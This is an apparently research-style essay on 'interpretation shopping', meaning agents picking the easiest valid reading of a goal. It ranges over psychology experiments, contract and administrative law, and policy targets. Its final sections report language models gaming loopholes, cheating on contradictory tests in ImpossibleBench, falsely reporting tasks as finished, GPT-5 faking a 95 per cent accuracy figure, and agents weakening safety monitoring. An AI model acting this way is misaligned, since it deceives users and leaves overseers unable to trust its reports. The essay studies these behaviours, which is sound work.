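David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg tested this idea in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989) by asking students to compare themselves with their peers. The students rated themselves more favourably on traits that can describe many kinds of behaviour, such as being sophisticated, than on traits that describe few, such as being punctual. The effect shrank when the researchers narrowed the criteria the students could use. It is hard to see why the vagueness of a trait would have mattered if the students had simply been boasting.

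But a link between people's strengths and their definitions doesn't prove that they choose definitions for convenience. Someone may drive cautiously because they already believed that good drivers are cautious. People may also base their definitions on their own habits because those are the first examples that come to mind. To distinguish these explanations from shopping, researchers have to change which definition is convenient and see whether people change theirs.

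Dunning and McElwee came close to doing this in *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* (1995), which reports five studies. They found that people who described themselves as dominant associated the trait with its more desirable behaviours, while those who didn't associated it with the less desirable ones. When given a reason to change how they described themselves, people tended to do so by revising their idea of what the trait involved, because their old definition had become less flattering. Of the findings described here, this one supports interpretation shopping most directly.

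This evidence still doesn't show drift. The participants were describing themselves, and a person can hold a flattering definition of leadership without leading any differently. The woman who redefines "fluent" is relevant to this argument mainly if she then stops studying. To show drift, researchers would also have to follow people through several revisions of the same goal and check whether each version became the starting point for the next.

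### The need for a plausible justification

People can't adopt just any definition that suits them. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion are more likely to reach it, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. They rely more on whatever ways of thinking seem likely to produce that conclusion, whereas people who want to be accurate rely more on those they consider most appropriate.

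The requirement that a justification seem reasonable limits people much as a minimum standard of fit limits an artificial agent. In the driving example, if only two of the four skills could plausibly define good driving, the share of drivers who could call themselves better than most would fall from 94 to 75 per cent. But the requirement is a weaker safeguard than de Blanc's measure of fit, because people often judge their own justifications and want them to seem reasonable.

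Clear definitions leave less to that person's judgement. Behavioral Scientist reports that specifying what it means to be smart, honest or a good driver substantially reduces people's tendency to overrate themselves. If the woman learning Spanish had resolved to pass a particular exam, she would have had little room to redefine success, though she could still have decided that the exam was worthless if she failed it.

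### Convenient odds

A convenient interpretation can also lead people to treat others worse. *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010) used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with someone who has no say. The dictators chose between a fairly even split and a less generous one that also made the other person's payment depend on a lottery. Sometimes they knew the lottery gave an even chance of winning, and sometimes the odds were ambiguous.

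Dictators chose the unfair option more often when the other person's odds were ambiguous, even though people usually dislike ambiguous odds.

For example, suppose the lottery pays $6 and the dictator thinks it would be indecent to leave the other person with less than $3.50 on average. If he knows the chance of winning is 50 per cent, the lottery is worth $3 and he has to reject the unfair option. If he doesn't know the odds, he can guess 60 per cent and value the lottery at $3.60. He can then take the unfair option without lowering his standard of decency.

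Strictly, this dictator chose a convenient belief about a lottery rather than a convenient reading of "decent", but he took advantage of a gap in the evidence, just as a shopper does when choosing a reading. The finding also improves on the self-rating studies because the interpretation accompanied a real decision about money.

It is unclear how general the effect is. Muharam notes in a bachelor's thesis that researchers haven't agreed on whether ambiguity and known risk affect selfish behaviour differently, and contrasts Haisley and Weber's result with a 2018 study by Garcia, Massoni and Villeval.

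Haisley and Weber also tried two ways of correcting the bias, described in an earlier version of the paper, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (2005). Paying dictators to be accurate didn't remove their favourable view of the ambiguous lottery. That view and the extra unfairness both disappeared when dictators were held to the attitude towards ambiguity they had expressed at the start, when they had nothing to gain from a favourable view. In this experiment at least, committing people to an interpretation before they had a stake in it worked better than rewarding them for accuracy afterwards.

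## Self-serving readings of contracts, rules and official targets

A woman who redefines "fluent" has only herself to convince, but a company that reads its contract in a convenient way answers to the other party, who can ask a court to decide what the words mean. Government bodies are often in between, because they may have both an obligation and some official authority to interpret it.

### What counts as chicken

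In May 1957 a New York company, B.N.S., agreed to sell frozen chicken in two sizes, 1½ to 2 pounds and 2½ to 3 pounds, to Frigaliment, a Swiss importer. The larger birds turned out to be old stewing birds, and Frigaliment sued, arguing that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for frying. B.N.S. argued that it meant any chicken of the right weight and quality. Judge Henry Friendly noted in his 1960 opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, that dictionaries give both meanings.

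Friendly looked for evidence that would favour one reading over the other. Frigaliment pointed out that the smaller birds had to be young, because old ones don't come in that size, and argued that the larger ones must be young too. Friendly replied that a seller could fill an order for apples of two sizes with two different kinds of apple. Frigaliment also said it had deliberately used the English word "chicken" in its German cables, because the German *Huhn* includes stewing birds. But the seller's negotiator testified that when he asked Frigaliment's go-between whether it meant *Huhn*, the go-between said yes. Witnesses from the poultry trade disagreed. One who supported the buyer admitted that he asked for a "broiler" when he wanted a young bird, as Schane recounts in *Ambiguity and Misunderstanding in the Law*.

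Friendly also considered the price. Young birds of the larger size then cost 35 to 37 cents a pound and stewing birds about 30, while Frigaliment was paying 33. On the 125,000 pounds of larger birds in the two contracts, B.N.S. would make $3,750 by supplying stewing birds and lose between $2,500 and $5,000 by supplying young ones. B.N.S.'s reading served its own interests, but Friendly counted the price in its favour because Frigaliment couldn't have expected a seller to take a loss on purpose.

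So the fact that a reading is easier to satisfy can be legitimate evidence of what the parties meant, as long as they knew it was easier when they made the agreement. If young birds had become expensive only after the contract, B.N.S. would have had a motive for its reading, but the price would not have been evidence of what the parties meant.

Schane thinks the two readings were about equally tenable by the end, and that Frigaliment lost because, as the plaintiff, it had the burden of proving that the contract used the narrower meaning and hadn't met it. This way of breaking a tie is somewhat arbitrary, since the result might have been different if Frigaliment had refused to pay and B.N.S. had sued. But it doesn't depend on which reading is easier for the seller to satisfy.

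Courts can also refuse to choose between readings, as in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864). A buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless, but two ships of that name were leaving Bombay, one in October and the other in December, and each party had a different one in mind. Nothing favoured either ship, so the court held that there was no binding contract. An agent with a tie between readings can't refuse to choose, because it has to do something, even if it only waits.

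### Taking the cheapest option

Some contracts openly give the promisor a choice. In *Standard Sugar Refinery v. Castano* (1890), a seller in Cuba had agreed to supply a cargo of 700 to 800 tons of sugar at 4⅛ cents a pound. It couldn't find a ship of the right size, so it loaded 841 tons onto a larger one. By the time the sugar reached Boston, the price was 5 cents. The seller delivered 700 tons at the contract price and sold the rest to someone else. The buyer wanted more, and another 100 tons would have saved the buyer about $1,960. The court decided for the seller because 700 tons was enough to meet the seller's obligation, and the seller was entitled to the "least burdensome" alternative.

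English courts apply the same rule when they assess damages. If a seller promises 800 to 1,200 tons of something and delivers none, the buyer receives compensation for 800 tons, even if the seller would probably have delivered more. The usual justification is that nobody should have to pay for failing to do what they never promised. McLauchlan rejects this in *An Unsound Rule for the Assessment of Contract Damages* (2022). He borrows an example in which a seller promises two, three or four widgets and would have supplied four, but supplies none. The buyer is four widgets worse off than if the seller had kept the promise, so McLauchlan thinks the court should award damages for four. He would still let courts assume that the person who made a promise would have done the minimum when there is no evidence otherwise.

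The rule does not permit interpretation shopping, in which an agent treats doubt about its principal's meaning as if the principal had offered it a choice. The sugar contract had one meaning, that any amount from 700 to 800 tons would do, and the seller chose an action that satisfied it. The seller would have been shopping if it had decided that a "ton" was 2,000 pounds instead of the 2,240 pounds both sides were using, which would have let it deliver 168,000 pounds less.

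### Two aircraft that never had to fly

Even when a contract gives one party a real choice, courts may limit how that party uses it. An English court held that an employer with discretion over a bonus had to exercise it rationally and in good faith, so it couldn't simply set the bonus at zero. In *Paula Lee v. Zehil* (1983), a company had agreed to buy at least 16,000 garments each season. The judge held that it had to select them reasonably and couldn't just take the cheapest ones from a single range, but he based the damages on the cheapest reasonable selection.

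The airline bmibaby argued for something closer to a trivial reading of its contract with Durham Tees Valley Airport. It had agreed to establish an operation with two aircraft based there, under a contract that ran until April 2014. The routes lost about £7.2 million between 2003 and 2006, and the airline left in November 2006. When the airport sued, bmibaby accepted that it had promised to base two aircraft there but denied that it had promised to fly them.

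The Court of Appeal rejected this reading in its 2010 judgment, published by the National Archives. Lord Justice Patten saw no commercial sense in requiring an airline to keep two passenger aircraft at an airport without using them. The contract was for an "operation", and the airline accepted that operating an aircraft meant flying it.

bmibaby had a second argument. If it did have to fly, it said, the contract was too vague to enforce, because it gave no minimum number of flights. Lord Justice Toulson answered that a court didn't need to know the minimum in advance. It only had to be able to tell, from what had actually happened, whether the airline had stopped operating altogether. To work out damages, the court would ask how many flights the airline would have run if it had kept the contract and looked after its own commercial interests, without acting uncommercially just to spite the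 airport.

### Doubtful terms and terms with no effect

A contract may be vague because one party wrote it that way. American contract law addresses this in section 206 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, reproduced by Trans-Lex, the preferred meaning is generally the reasonable one that is worse for whoever supplied the words.

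A small example shows why the rule asks more of courts than neutrality. Suppose a company can write a clear term worth 5 to it, or a vague one with two readings, worth 3 and 8. If the company gets to choose the reading, the vague term is worth 8. If a neutral court is equally likely to choose either, the vague term is worth 5.5 on average, so the company will still write it. If courts always choose the reading worth 3, the company does better with the clear term.

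Another rule, in Section 203 of the Restatement (also reprinted by Open Casebook), applies directly to trivial readings. It favors a reading that gives every term a reasonable, lawful and effective meaning over one that leaves some part "of no effect". Lawyers call this rule the canon of effectiveness. The reasoning is that people seldom agree to terms that do nothing.

The publisher Random House lost a case in 2001 partly for this reason. It had the right to publish several novels "in book form" and argued that this included ebooks, since an ebook contains the complete text. But its contracts also had separate clauses for book club and reprint editions, which contain the complete text too. The court rejected the publisher's reading because it would have made those clauses unnecessary. The canon isn't absolute, because people sometimes repeat themselves, especially in standard forms.

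The canon also doesn't exclude every easy reading. US law restricts machine guns, which it defines as weapons that fire more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a rifle's recoil slide the rifle back and forth against the shooter's finger, so that it fires almost as fast as a machine gun. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the government argued that the law would be easy to evade if it didn't cover bump stocks. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it didn't, and the majority answered that the law was far from useless because it still applied to ordinary machine guns. The dissenting justices also appealed to the canon, and Verdict's *Why the Supreme Court's Decision in Garland v. Cargill* (2024) takes their side.

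Under the majority's approach, the canon excludes a reading that gives a text no effect but allows one that gives it less effect than its authors probably wanted. If an agent has to keep a room at 20 degrees, the canon would exclude a reading that every action satisfies, but not one that only requires heating the air within a metre of the thermometer.

### Agencies that interpret their own rules

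US government agencies write regulations and also apply them. Since *Seminole Rock* in 1945, courts have generally accepted an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation unless that reading was plainly wrong. Lawyers now call this Auer deference, after a 1997 case.

The law professor John Manning criticized the practice in *Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules* (1996). When Congress writes a vague statute, somebody else decides what it means, but an agency that writes a vague regulation can choose the meaning later. Manning argued that deference therefore rewards vague drafting. The public gets less warning of what the law requires, and the agency can change its policy without the formal consultation that a new regulation would need. The agency is like the company in the example above that gets to choose its own reading, and so prefers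 the vague term worth 8. Manning wanted courts to give an agency's reading only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

The Supreme Court considered this objection in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, applied for disability benefits in 1982, and the Department of Veterans Affairs turned him down. In 2006 the department accepted his claim but refused to backdate it. Its regulation allowed an earlier date if the department had overlooked "relevant" service records. Kisor had found records of his time in combat, but the department decided they weren't relevant because it had refused him in the 1980s for lack of a diagnosis, not for lack of combat experience. This reading saved the department money, and a lower court had deferred to it.

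Justice Elena Kagan defended deference, arguing that the agency that wrote a regulation is often best placed to know its purpose, and that many disputes depend on technical matters that judges don't understand. Agencies also answer to an elected president, and a single agency can apply a rule more consistently than hundreds of courts. She said there was "no real evidence" for Manning's argument that agencies write vague rules to gain deference, Courthouse News Service reported. Agencies have reasons to write clear rules, which are easier for people to comply with and harder for a later administration to reinterpret.

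Daniel Walters tested Manning's prediction in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm* (2019) by measuring the vagueness of federal regulations over several decades. He found no sign that agencies wrote more vaguely after the 1997 decision. The incentive Manning described may exist but be too weak to matter. Agencies may also have expected deference before 1997, since *Seminole Rock* was by then half a century old.

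Five Supreme Court justices voted to keep Auer deference, but largely out of respect for precedent, according to WilmerHale's *A Divided Supreme Court Narrowly Upholds Auer Deference* (2019). They also restricted it in that case, *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), by requiring judges to first try to settle a regulation's meaning from its text, structure, history and purpose. If the regulation is still truly ambiguous, a judge can defer only to a reasonable reading that is the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its considered judgement. Courts shouldn't defer to a "convenient litigating position" or to a new reading that takes people by surprise.

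These conditions let an agency choose between readings but make it harder to choose one for convenience. They didn't help Kisor. The lower court looked at his case again in 2020 and sided with the department. It decided that "relevant" had only one reasonable meaning, which was also the one that suited the department, so it didn't need to defer.

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference, which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Skadden's *Prequel to Loper Bright Shows What Decisions May Look Like* (2024) presents the bump stock case, decided two weeks earlier, as a preview of how judges would now interpret statutes for themselves. Judges can still consider an agency's views, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. But *Loper Bright* didn't overrule *Kisor*. This is odd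 from Manning's point of view, because deference survived only where an agency interprets its own words.

### States that chose their own passing scores

The people who must meet an official target can often define its terms without review by a court. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required US states to make all their students "proficient" in reading and mathematics by 2014. Schools that fell behind faced sanctions, but each state chose its own tests and decided what score counted as proficient.

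Some states took advantage of this. Colorado counted students in its existing "partially proficient" category as proficient for federal purposes, while keeping a stricter standard for its own. Because it used both meanings at once, it is hard to believe that it simply had a different view of what proficiency was. Michigan initially listed 1,513 schools as needing improvement. Sam Dillon reported in the *New York Times* in 2003 that officials then lowered the share of students who had to pass, from 75 to 42 per cent in high school English, and that the number of listed schools fell to 216.

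The federal government could compare the states because they also had to take part in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test given to samples of students across the country. If 80 per cent of a state's fourth-graders were proficient on its own test, researchers found the NAEP score that 80 per cent of its fourth-graders reached and treated it as equivalent to the state's passing score. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (2009), published by the National Center for Education Statistics, reported that 31 states had a fourth-grade reading standard below NAEP's "basic" level in 2007. "Basic" is one level below "proficient" on NAEP. Between 2005 and 2007, 15 states lowered at least one of their standards by this measure and eight raised at least one.

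These comparisons don't prove that 15 states sought an easier definition. The method infers a state's standard from the share of students who pass. If teachers prepare students so narrowly for the state test that the pass rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent with no improvement on NAEP, the state's standard will appear to have fallen even if its passing score never changed. NAEP also sets a demanding level for "proficient", which its administrators don't equate with working at grade level, so a state could reasonably aim lower. The figures are better evidence that states had no common definition of "proficient" than of why each state chose its own.

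### Halving hunger and poverty

The philosopher Thomas Pogge accused the world's governments of something similar in *The First United Nations Millennium Development Goal* (2004). At a 1996 summit in Rome, they had promised to halve the number of undernourished people by 2015. In the UN's Millennium Declaration of 2000, they promised instead to halve the proportion of people who were hungry or extremely poor. The Millennium Development Goal that followed measured that proportion as a share of the population of developing countries, which was growing faster than the world's, and counted progress from 1990.

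Each change made the goal easier. The population of developing countries grew by roughly 45 per cent between 1990 and 2015, so a promise to halve the share of people who were poor became a promise to reduce their number by only a little over a quarter (0.5 × 1.45 ≈ 0.73). Starting from 1990 also let governments count a decade of progress, much of it in China, from before they made the promise.

The goal's defenders have reasonable answers. The Rome promise was about hunger, not income. That same year, the OECD's development committee of rich countries proposed halving the proportion of people in extreme poverty, so using a proportion wasn't a later invention. A proportion also shows how likely a person is to be poor, and is arguably a fairer measure than a total for a country whose population is growing. Jan Vandemoortele, a UN official who helped draw up the goals, explained that they were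 based on global progress continuing at its 1970s and 1980s pace for 25 years from 1990, so a later starting date would have made them unrealistic.

The choice of reading made little difference to the verdict on poverty but a large difference to the verdict on hunger. The UN reported in 2015 that the number of extremely poor people had fallen from 1.9 billion in 1990 to 836 million in 2015, so even the absolute number had more than halved. The UN's food agency estimated the same year that the undernourished share of people in developing regions had fallen from 23.3 to 12.9 per cent since the early 1990s, a reduction of 45 per cent, which nearly met the goal. Their number had fallen by only 21 per cent, from 991 million to 780 million, so governments had clearly broken the promise they made in Rome.

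Pogge is right that the wording became less demanding. It is harder to establish that governments chose it for that reason, since each change also had an ordinary technical justification. One would expect such a justification both from honest statisticians and from people who needed their choice to seem reasonable.

### Whether judges read neutrally

Having a judge, rather than the party that benefits, choose the reading doesn't guarantee a neutral choice, because judges have preferences too. They also have many canons of interpretation to choose from, and in 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn matched 28 of them with counter-canons that point the other way. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, describes a long-standing question about whether judges use canons to discover the ordinary meaning of a text or only to justify the result they wanted.

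Much can depend on whether a judge calls a text ambiguous. The usual test is whether it has more than one reasonable interpretation. In New York, for example, the parties to a contract can bring in outside evidence if the contract is ambiguous, and under *Kisor* a court can defer only if the rule is ambiguous. The legal writer Bryan Garner remarks in *Ambiguity in Law* that judges constantly discuss ambiguity but seldom want to admit that the text in front of them is ambiguous.

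Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani studied judgements about whether a legal text is ambiguous in *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). Calling a text ambiguous might mean that the judge is unsure what it means, or that ordinary readers would disagree about it, according to the abstract posted by Blackman (2009) in *New Article*. The researchers surveyed nearly 1,000 law students. Some questions asked whether the students themselves found a statute ambiguous, and others asked whether ordinary readers of English would be likely to agree on its meaning. The researchers then compared the answers with the students' policy preferences.

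When the students judged ambiguity for themselves, their policy preferences strongly biased their answers. The researchers found no such bias when the students predicted how ordinary readers would understand the text. The students had nothing personal to gain from either reading, so preferring an outcome was enough to affect how clear the words seemed. Judges may behave differently, since they have more training and must defend their decisions in public. But the study suggests that bias depends on the question an interpreter has to answer, as well as on who the interpreter is. A prediction about other readers can turn out to be wrong, which leaves less room for the interpreter's own wishes.

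Not all of these legal safeguards would suit an agent working for a principal. The principal could choose between readings itself, as a court does, and a presumption against readings with no effect would exclude trivial ones. But the principal usually writes the goal, so resolving doubtful terms against the drafter would favor the agent's easy reading. Doubt would have to count against whoever must carry out the goal, much as courts under *Kisor* should not defer to an agency's convenient litigating position.

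## Convenient readings of instructions by language models

A language model gets its goals first from training, which shapes what it tends to pursue, and then from instructions that developers and users give it in ordinary words. It could end up with a convenient reading at either stage, but training differs from interpretation shopping because it favours the goal that is easiest to learn rather than the one that is easiest to satisfy.

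### The easiest goal to learn

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal nobody intended from its training and pursues it competently.

During training, collecting the coin and going to the coin's usual location earned the same reward, so both readings of the goal fit the reward equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows that it can lead to goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict what the evaluator will say instead of to be honest, even if the evaluator was right every time.

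In training, one trip satisfied both goals, so ease of satisfaction can't have led the agent to favour one over the other. It could have mattered only after the coin moved. Suppose the coin is now two steps from the start and its old location is twenty steps away. An interpretation shopper that still considered both readings admissible would take the coin and stop, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal would walk past the coin to the old location.

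Researchers also have to rule out incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this partly with a game in which a mouse needs keys to open chests. The mouse can reach at most three chests, so if it carries more than three keys, it is still able to play but has probably come to value them too much.

### A card worth 10 points or 90

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) came closer to testing for interpretation shopping. In one of its card games, a player earns 10 points if the card is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has a letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The model holds a black, heart-shaped card with an H, so it earns 10 points if an H is enough by itself and 90 if the card must also be diamond-shaped.

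| Reading of the condition | Points | Points after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| (Diamond and white) or H | 10 | 90 |
| Diamond and (white or H) | 90 | 10 |

Every game had a partner with the payoffs swapped. The swap changes which reading has the higher payoff without changing how well either fits the words, as a test for interpretation shopping requires. A model that always groups the words the same way will get the higher payoff half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got it most often of the three commercial models, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but was still far from getting it every time.

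In one run, Claude worked out that it had earned 10 points. It then looked for another valid reading because its instructions asked for the maximum, and concluded, "I would argue for interpretation #2 and claim 90 points."

The models probably hadn't just misread the rules. When both groupings gave the lower payoff, Claude accepted it 93 per cent of the time and GPT-4o more than 99 per cent. When Choi and colleagues asked what the opponent would want, all three models always answered that the opponent would want them to score less. Those answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because what an opponent wants doesn't determine what a rule means. In a tax version of the experiment, models often chose the lower rate, but many also predicted that the government would prefer it, so they may have seen no conflict.

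In another experiment, a model had to keep as many gold rings or other objects as it could while complying with a user who asked for "some". In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object, even when it had 10,000, although it always recognised that the user wanted more than one. Claude, which exploited the card game most, gave away more than one. Whether a model shops for a convenient reading therefore seems to depend on the situation.

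All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers told them to pursue the goal that made one reading convenient. The results show that a model can interpret someone else's words to suit a goal it already has, but not that it would weaken its own goal to make success easier.

### Justifying what training rewarded

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, habits such as recommending an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then gave each model a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed these principles less and increasingly twisted them to justify what they did. One model that had learned to comply with harmful requests reasoned that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would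 lead to change.

The same thing happened in reverse, when a model trained to recommend waiting was given principles favoring the immediate payoff. The justifications therefore followed whatever training had rewarded. This differs from choosing the easiest reading, because recommending "now" takes no more effort than recommending "later". Many of the readings also wouldn't be admissible, because a clear instruction to prefer the later payoff leaves little to interpret.

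A bad justification can still be persuasive. Howe and Carroll had a second copy of Llama 3 8B check whether answers followed the constitution. As training went on, there were more answers that the checker correctly rejected when it saw them alone but approved when it also saw the trained model's reasoning. A stronger checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake on at most two of about 60 answers.

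It is hard to know whether the reasoning caused the behaviour. Except in the harmful-request tests, the main prompts asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, which invites rationalisation. A more direct prompt usually produced the same trend, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll point out that written reasoning can accurately record how a model reached its answer and still be motivated. A model could also choose an action for some other reason and add a convenient reading afterwards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already found models misreading the situation to justify actions that training had rewarded.

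### When the tests contradict the task

Coding agents often receive a task in two forms, a written specification and a set of tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests to contradict the specification. If the specification implied that a function should return 4, a test might require 5. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

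On short problems, GPT-5 cheated up to 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions, but only 1 per cent of the time when told to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. This suggests that it had mostly been resolving an ambiguity about whether the specification or the tests defined the real task, since it couldn't satisfy both. But GPT-5 cheated even without being explicitly told to pass the tests, doing so more than 85 per cent of the time when the instructions mentioned only the specification and a ban on modifying the tests.

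On larger problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time even under strict instructions. No reasonable reading of those instructions allowed cheating, so this looks more like disobedience than interpretation shopping.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents end a task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger problems fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 per cent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The rates may have fallen because flagging is an easy alternative to cheating. But adding the option also makes the instructions clearer, by showing that stopping is acceptable.

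*The Troy Moment* (2026) tested agents under two prompts with the same seven available actions, including stopping and referring the problem to a human. Only one prompt told the agents to stop if the tests were flawed. Anthropic's model Fable usually referred the problem and then stopped when the prompt lacked this instruction, and tended to stop directly when the prompt included it. Wording can therefore change what an agent does at a dead end even when its options stay the same.

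### What counts as finished

An agent can also make a task easier by deciding that it is already done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies misleading claims that agents made about their work. Of these, 235 (69.3 per cent) overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded them to a different branch from the one the user was trying to merge. It may have counted any upload as delivery, or it may not have noticed that the branch was wrong.

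In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers took away a tool that agents needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent across nine deployments, although the task was no closer to being finished. Taking away an action is a good way to test for interpretation shopping, but the researchers made two changes at once. Removing the tool made the whole task harder to complete, and assigning the step to another system made it more reasonable for an agent to take "complete" to mean that its own part was complete.

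### Whether agents ask what was meant

An agent that is unsure what its instructions mean can often ask, but one that is interpretation shopping would rather not ask if the answer might rule out the easy reading. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) corrupted parts of tasks and let five models ask for the missing requirements. In some failures, an agent that lacked a sorting rule chose the wrong box without asking for the rule. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a more convenient guess. When a user asked GPT-5 to make sure a proposal was accepted, it deleted the section on weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy of 37 per cent to 95 per cent.

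Neither agent necessarily compared two readings and picked the easier one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents by whether they ask about a vague request, state an assumption and continue, or show no sign of noticing the vagueness. An agent that silently chose the easier reading would look the same as one that hadn't noticed the vagueness.

Unclear goals seem to reduce the amount of work agents do. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying the goals would raise the success rate by 15.3 percentage points. Agents would also process more text, including about 17,800 extra tokens (words or parts of words) when the goal had been entirely missing. The agents may have been choosing easier readings, but they also couldn't do work that nobody had told them about.

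Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, ran ten models in simulated public services, such as those for patients and students. Under open-ended instructions, the agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. With an explicit task, they produced something in 86.0 per cent. Reading the files and stopping looks like a trivial interpretation of the instructions, but it may also be the right one if the instructions required nothing in particular.

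Training can make agents better at asking for clarification. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and across vague and clear instructions it correctly judged whether it needed to ask 83.95 per cent of the time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a model that matched GPT-5 on vague software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. These results don't show whether agents avoid asking when the answer is likely to create more work. To test that, researchers would have to vary the amount of work the answer was likely to create.

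### Clearer rules and what developers tell models

Developers can also try to make the rules less ambiguous. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases.

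When a narrow and a broad reading led to opposite verdicts, all five models favoured the broad one on average. This doesn't show that models avoid interpretation shopping, because they had no stake in the verdicts and a broad reading isn't always harder to satisfy. Avoiding "harm" is harder if the word covers hurt feelings as well as injuries, but a broad reading of "encouraging liberty" can be easier to satisfy because more responses count.

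He and colleagues found that two remedies based on law generally reduced disagreement: telling every model to use the same interpretive strategy, adapted from legal canons, and rewriting the rules. On a scale where 0 means that all the interpreters agree and 1 means that they are evenly split, average disagreement about a rule on torture fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

The rewriting also made that rule less demanding. The original required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision only forbids promoting or condoning it. A response unrelated to torture, such as a soup recipe, satisfies the revised rule but arguably not the original. (One passage in the paper describes the change the other way round, but the printed rules match the description here.) The rules on privacy and on freedom of thought changed in the same way, from requiring respect to forbidding violations.

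A rule that every response satisfies would produce no disagreement, so a procedure that minimises disagreement can favour trivial rules. To limit this, He and colleagues penalised large edits in one of their two methods and asked seven people to check the revisions. Most of the checkers saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may still not match what the rule's author intended.

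Developers' own guidance relies more on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of the one with higher authority. This rules out a reading that fits only the wording, but the agent still has to decide what the spirit of an instruction is. Agents should also fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

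In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid motivated reasoning towards conclusions that would let it finish some version of a task, and to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply. Claude may also report that it can't see how to do a task as specified, so it can stop without finding an easier version.

Such guidance doesn't guarantee good readings. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

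### An experiment that would isolate ease

None of these studies replaced an agent's model of the world, but an experiment could imitate that change. Suppose a company asks an agent to write a personal letter to every active customer, and its database labels each customer as active or inactive. Partway through, the company switches to a database that records only who logged in this year and who paid this year. Among the customers the agent has already dealt with, all the active ones did both and the inactive ones did neither, so "active" could equally well mean "logged in this year" or "paid this year".

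Suppose 20 of the remaining customers have only logged in, 200 have only paid, and the agent has time for 100 letters. It can fully satisfy the first reading but only half satisfy the second. The experimenters would reverse the numbers in other runs. If the agent chose "logged in" 80 per cent of the time when that list was short and 30 per cent when it was long, a fixed preference for one reading couldn't explain the difference. The company would have written its instruction without knowing the numbers, so a short list wouldn't be evidence of what it meant, unlike the price of chicken in Judge Friendly's case.

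To check for misunderstanding, the experimenters could ask other copies of the agent that have no letters to write which customers the company probably meant. They would also leave out any instruction to save effort or maximise a score, because they want to find out whether the agent favours the easy reading without being told to.

Starting with the short list wouldn't prove the agent was shopping. An agent that gave each reading a fixed weight of one half would also start there, because each letter to that list adds more to its expected score. But it would use its remaining time to write to 80 people on the other list, for an expected score of 0.70. If asking the company took no time, it would ask, because knowing the answer would raise its expected score to 0.75. A shopper would expect 1.00 after 20 letters and would have no reason to write more or to ask.

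The experimenters could compare these runs with runs where both lists had 200 names. Ease would be the most likely explanation if agents usually asked when both lists were long but, when one was short, wrote only those 20 letters without asking and reported that they had finished.

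## Is it irrational to choose the easiest of equally valid readings?

An experiment could show that an agent shops for interpretations without showing that the agent has done anything wrong. Someone might defend the agent like this:

1. Several readings of the goal are equally valid.
2. When readings are equally valid, nothing counts against choosing any of them.
3. A satisfied goal is better than an unsatisfied one.
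4. So the agent may choose the reading that is easiest to satisfy, and perhaps it should.

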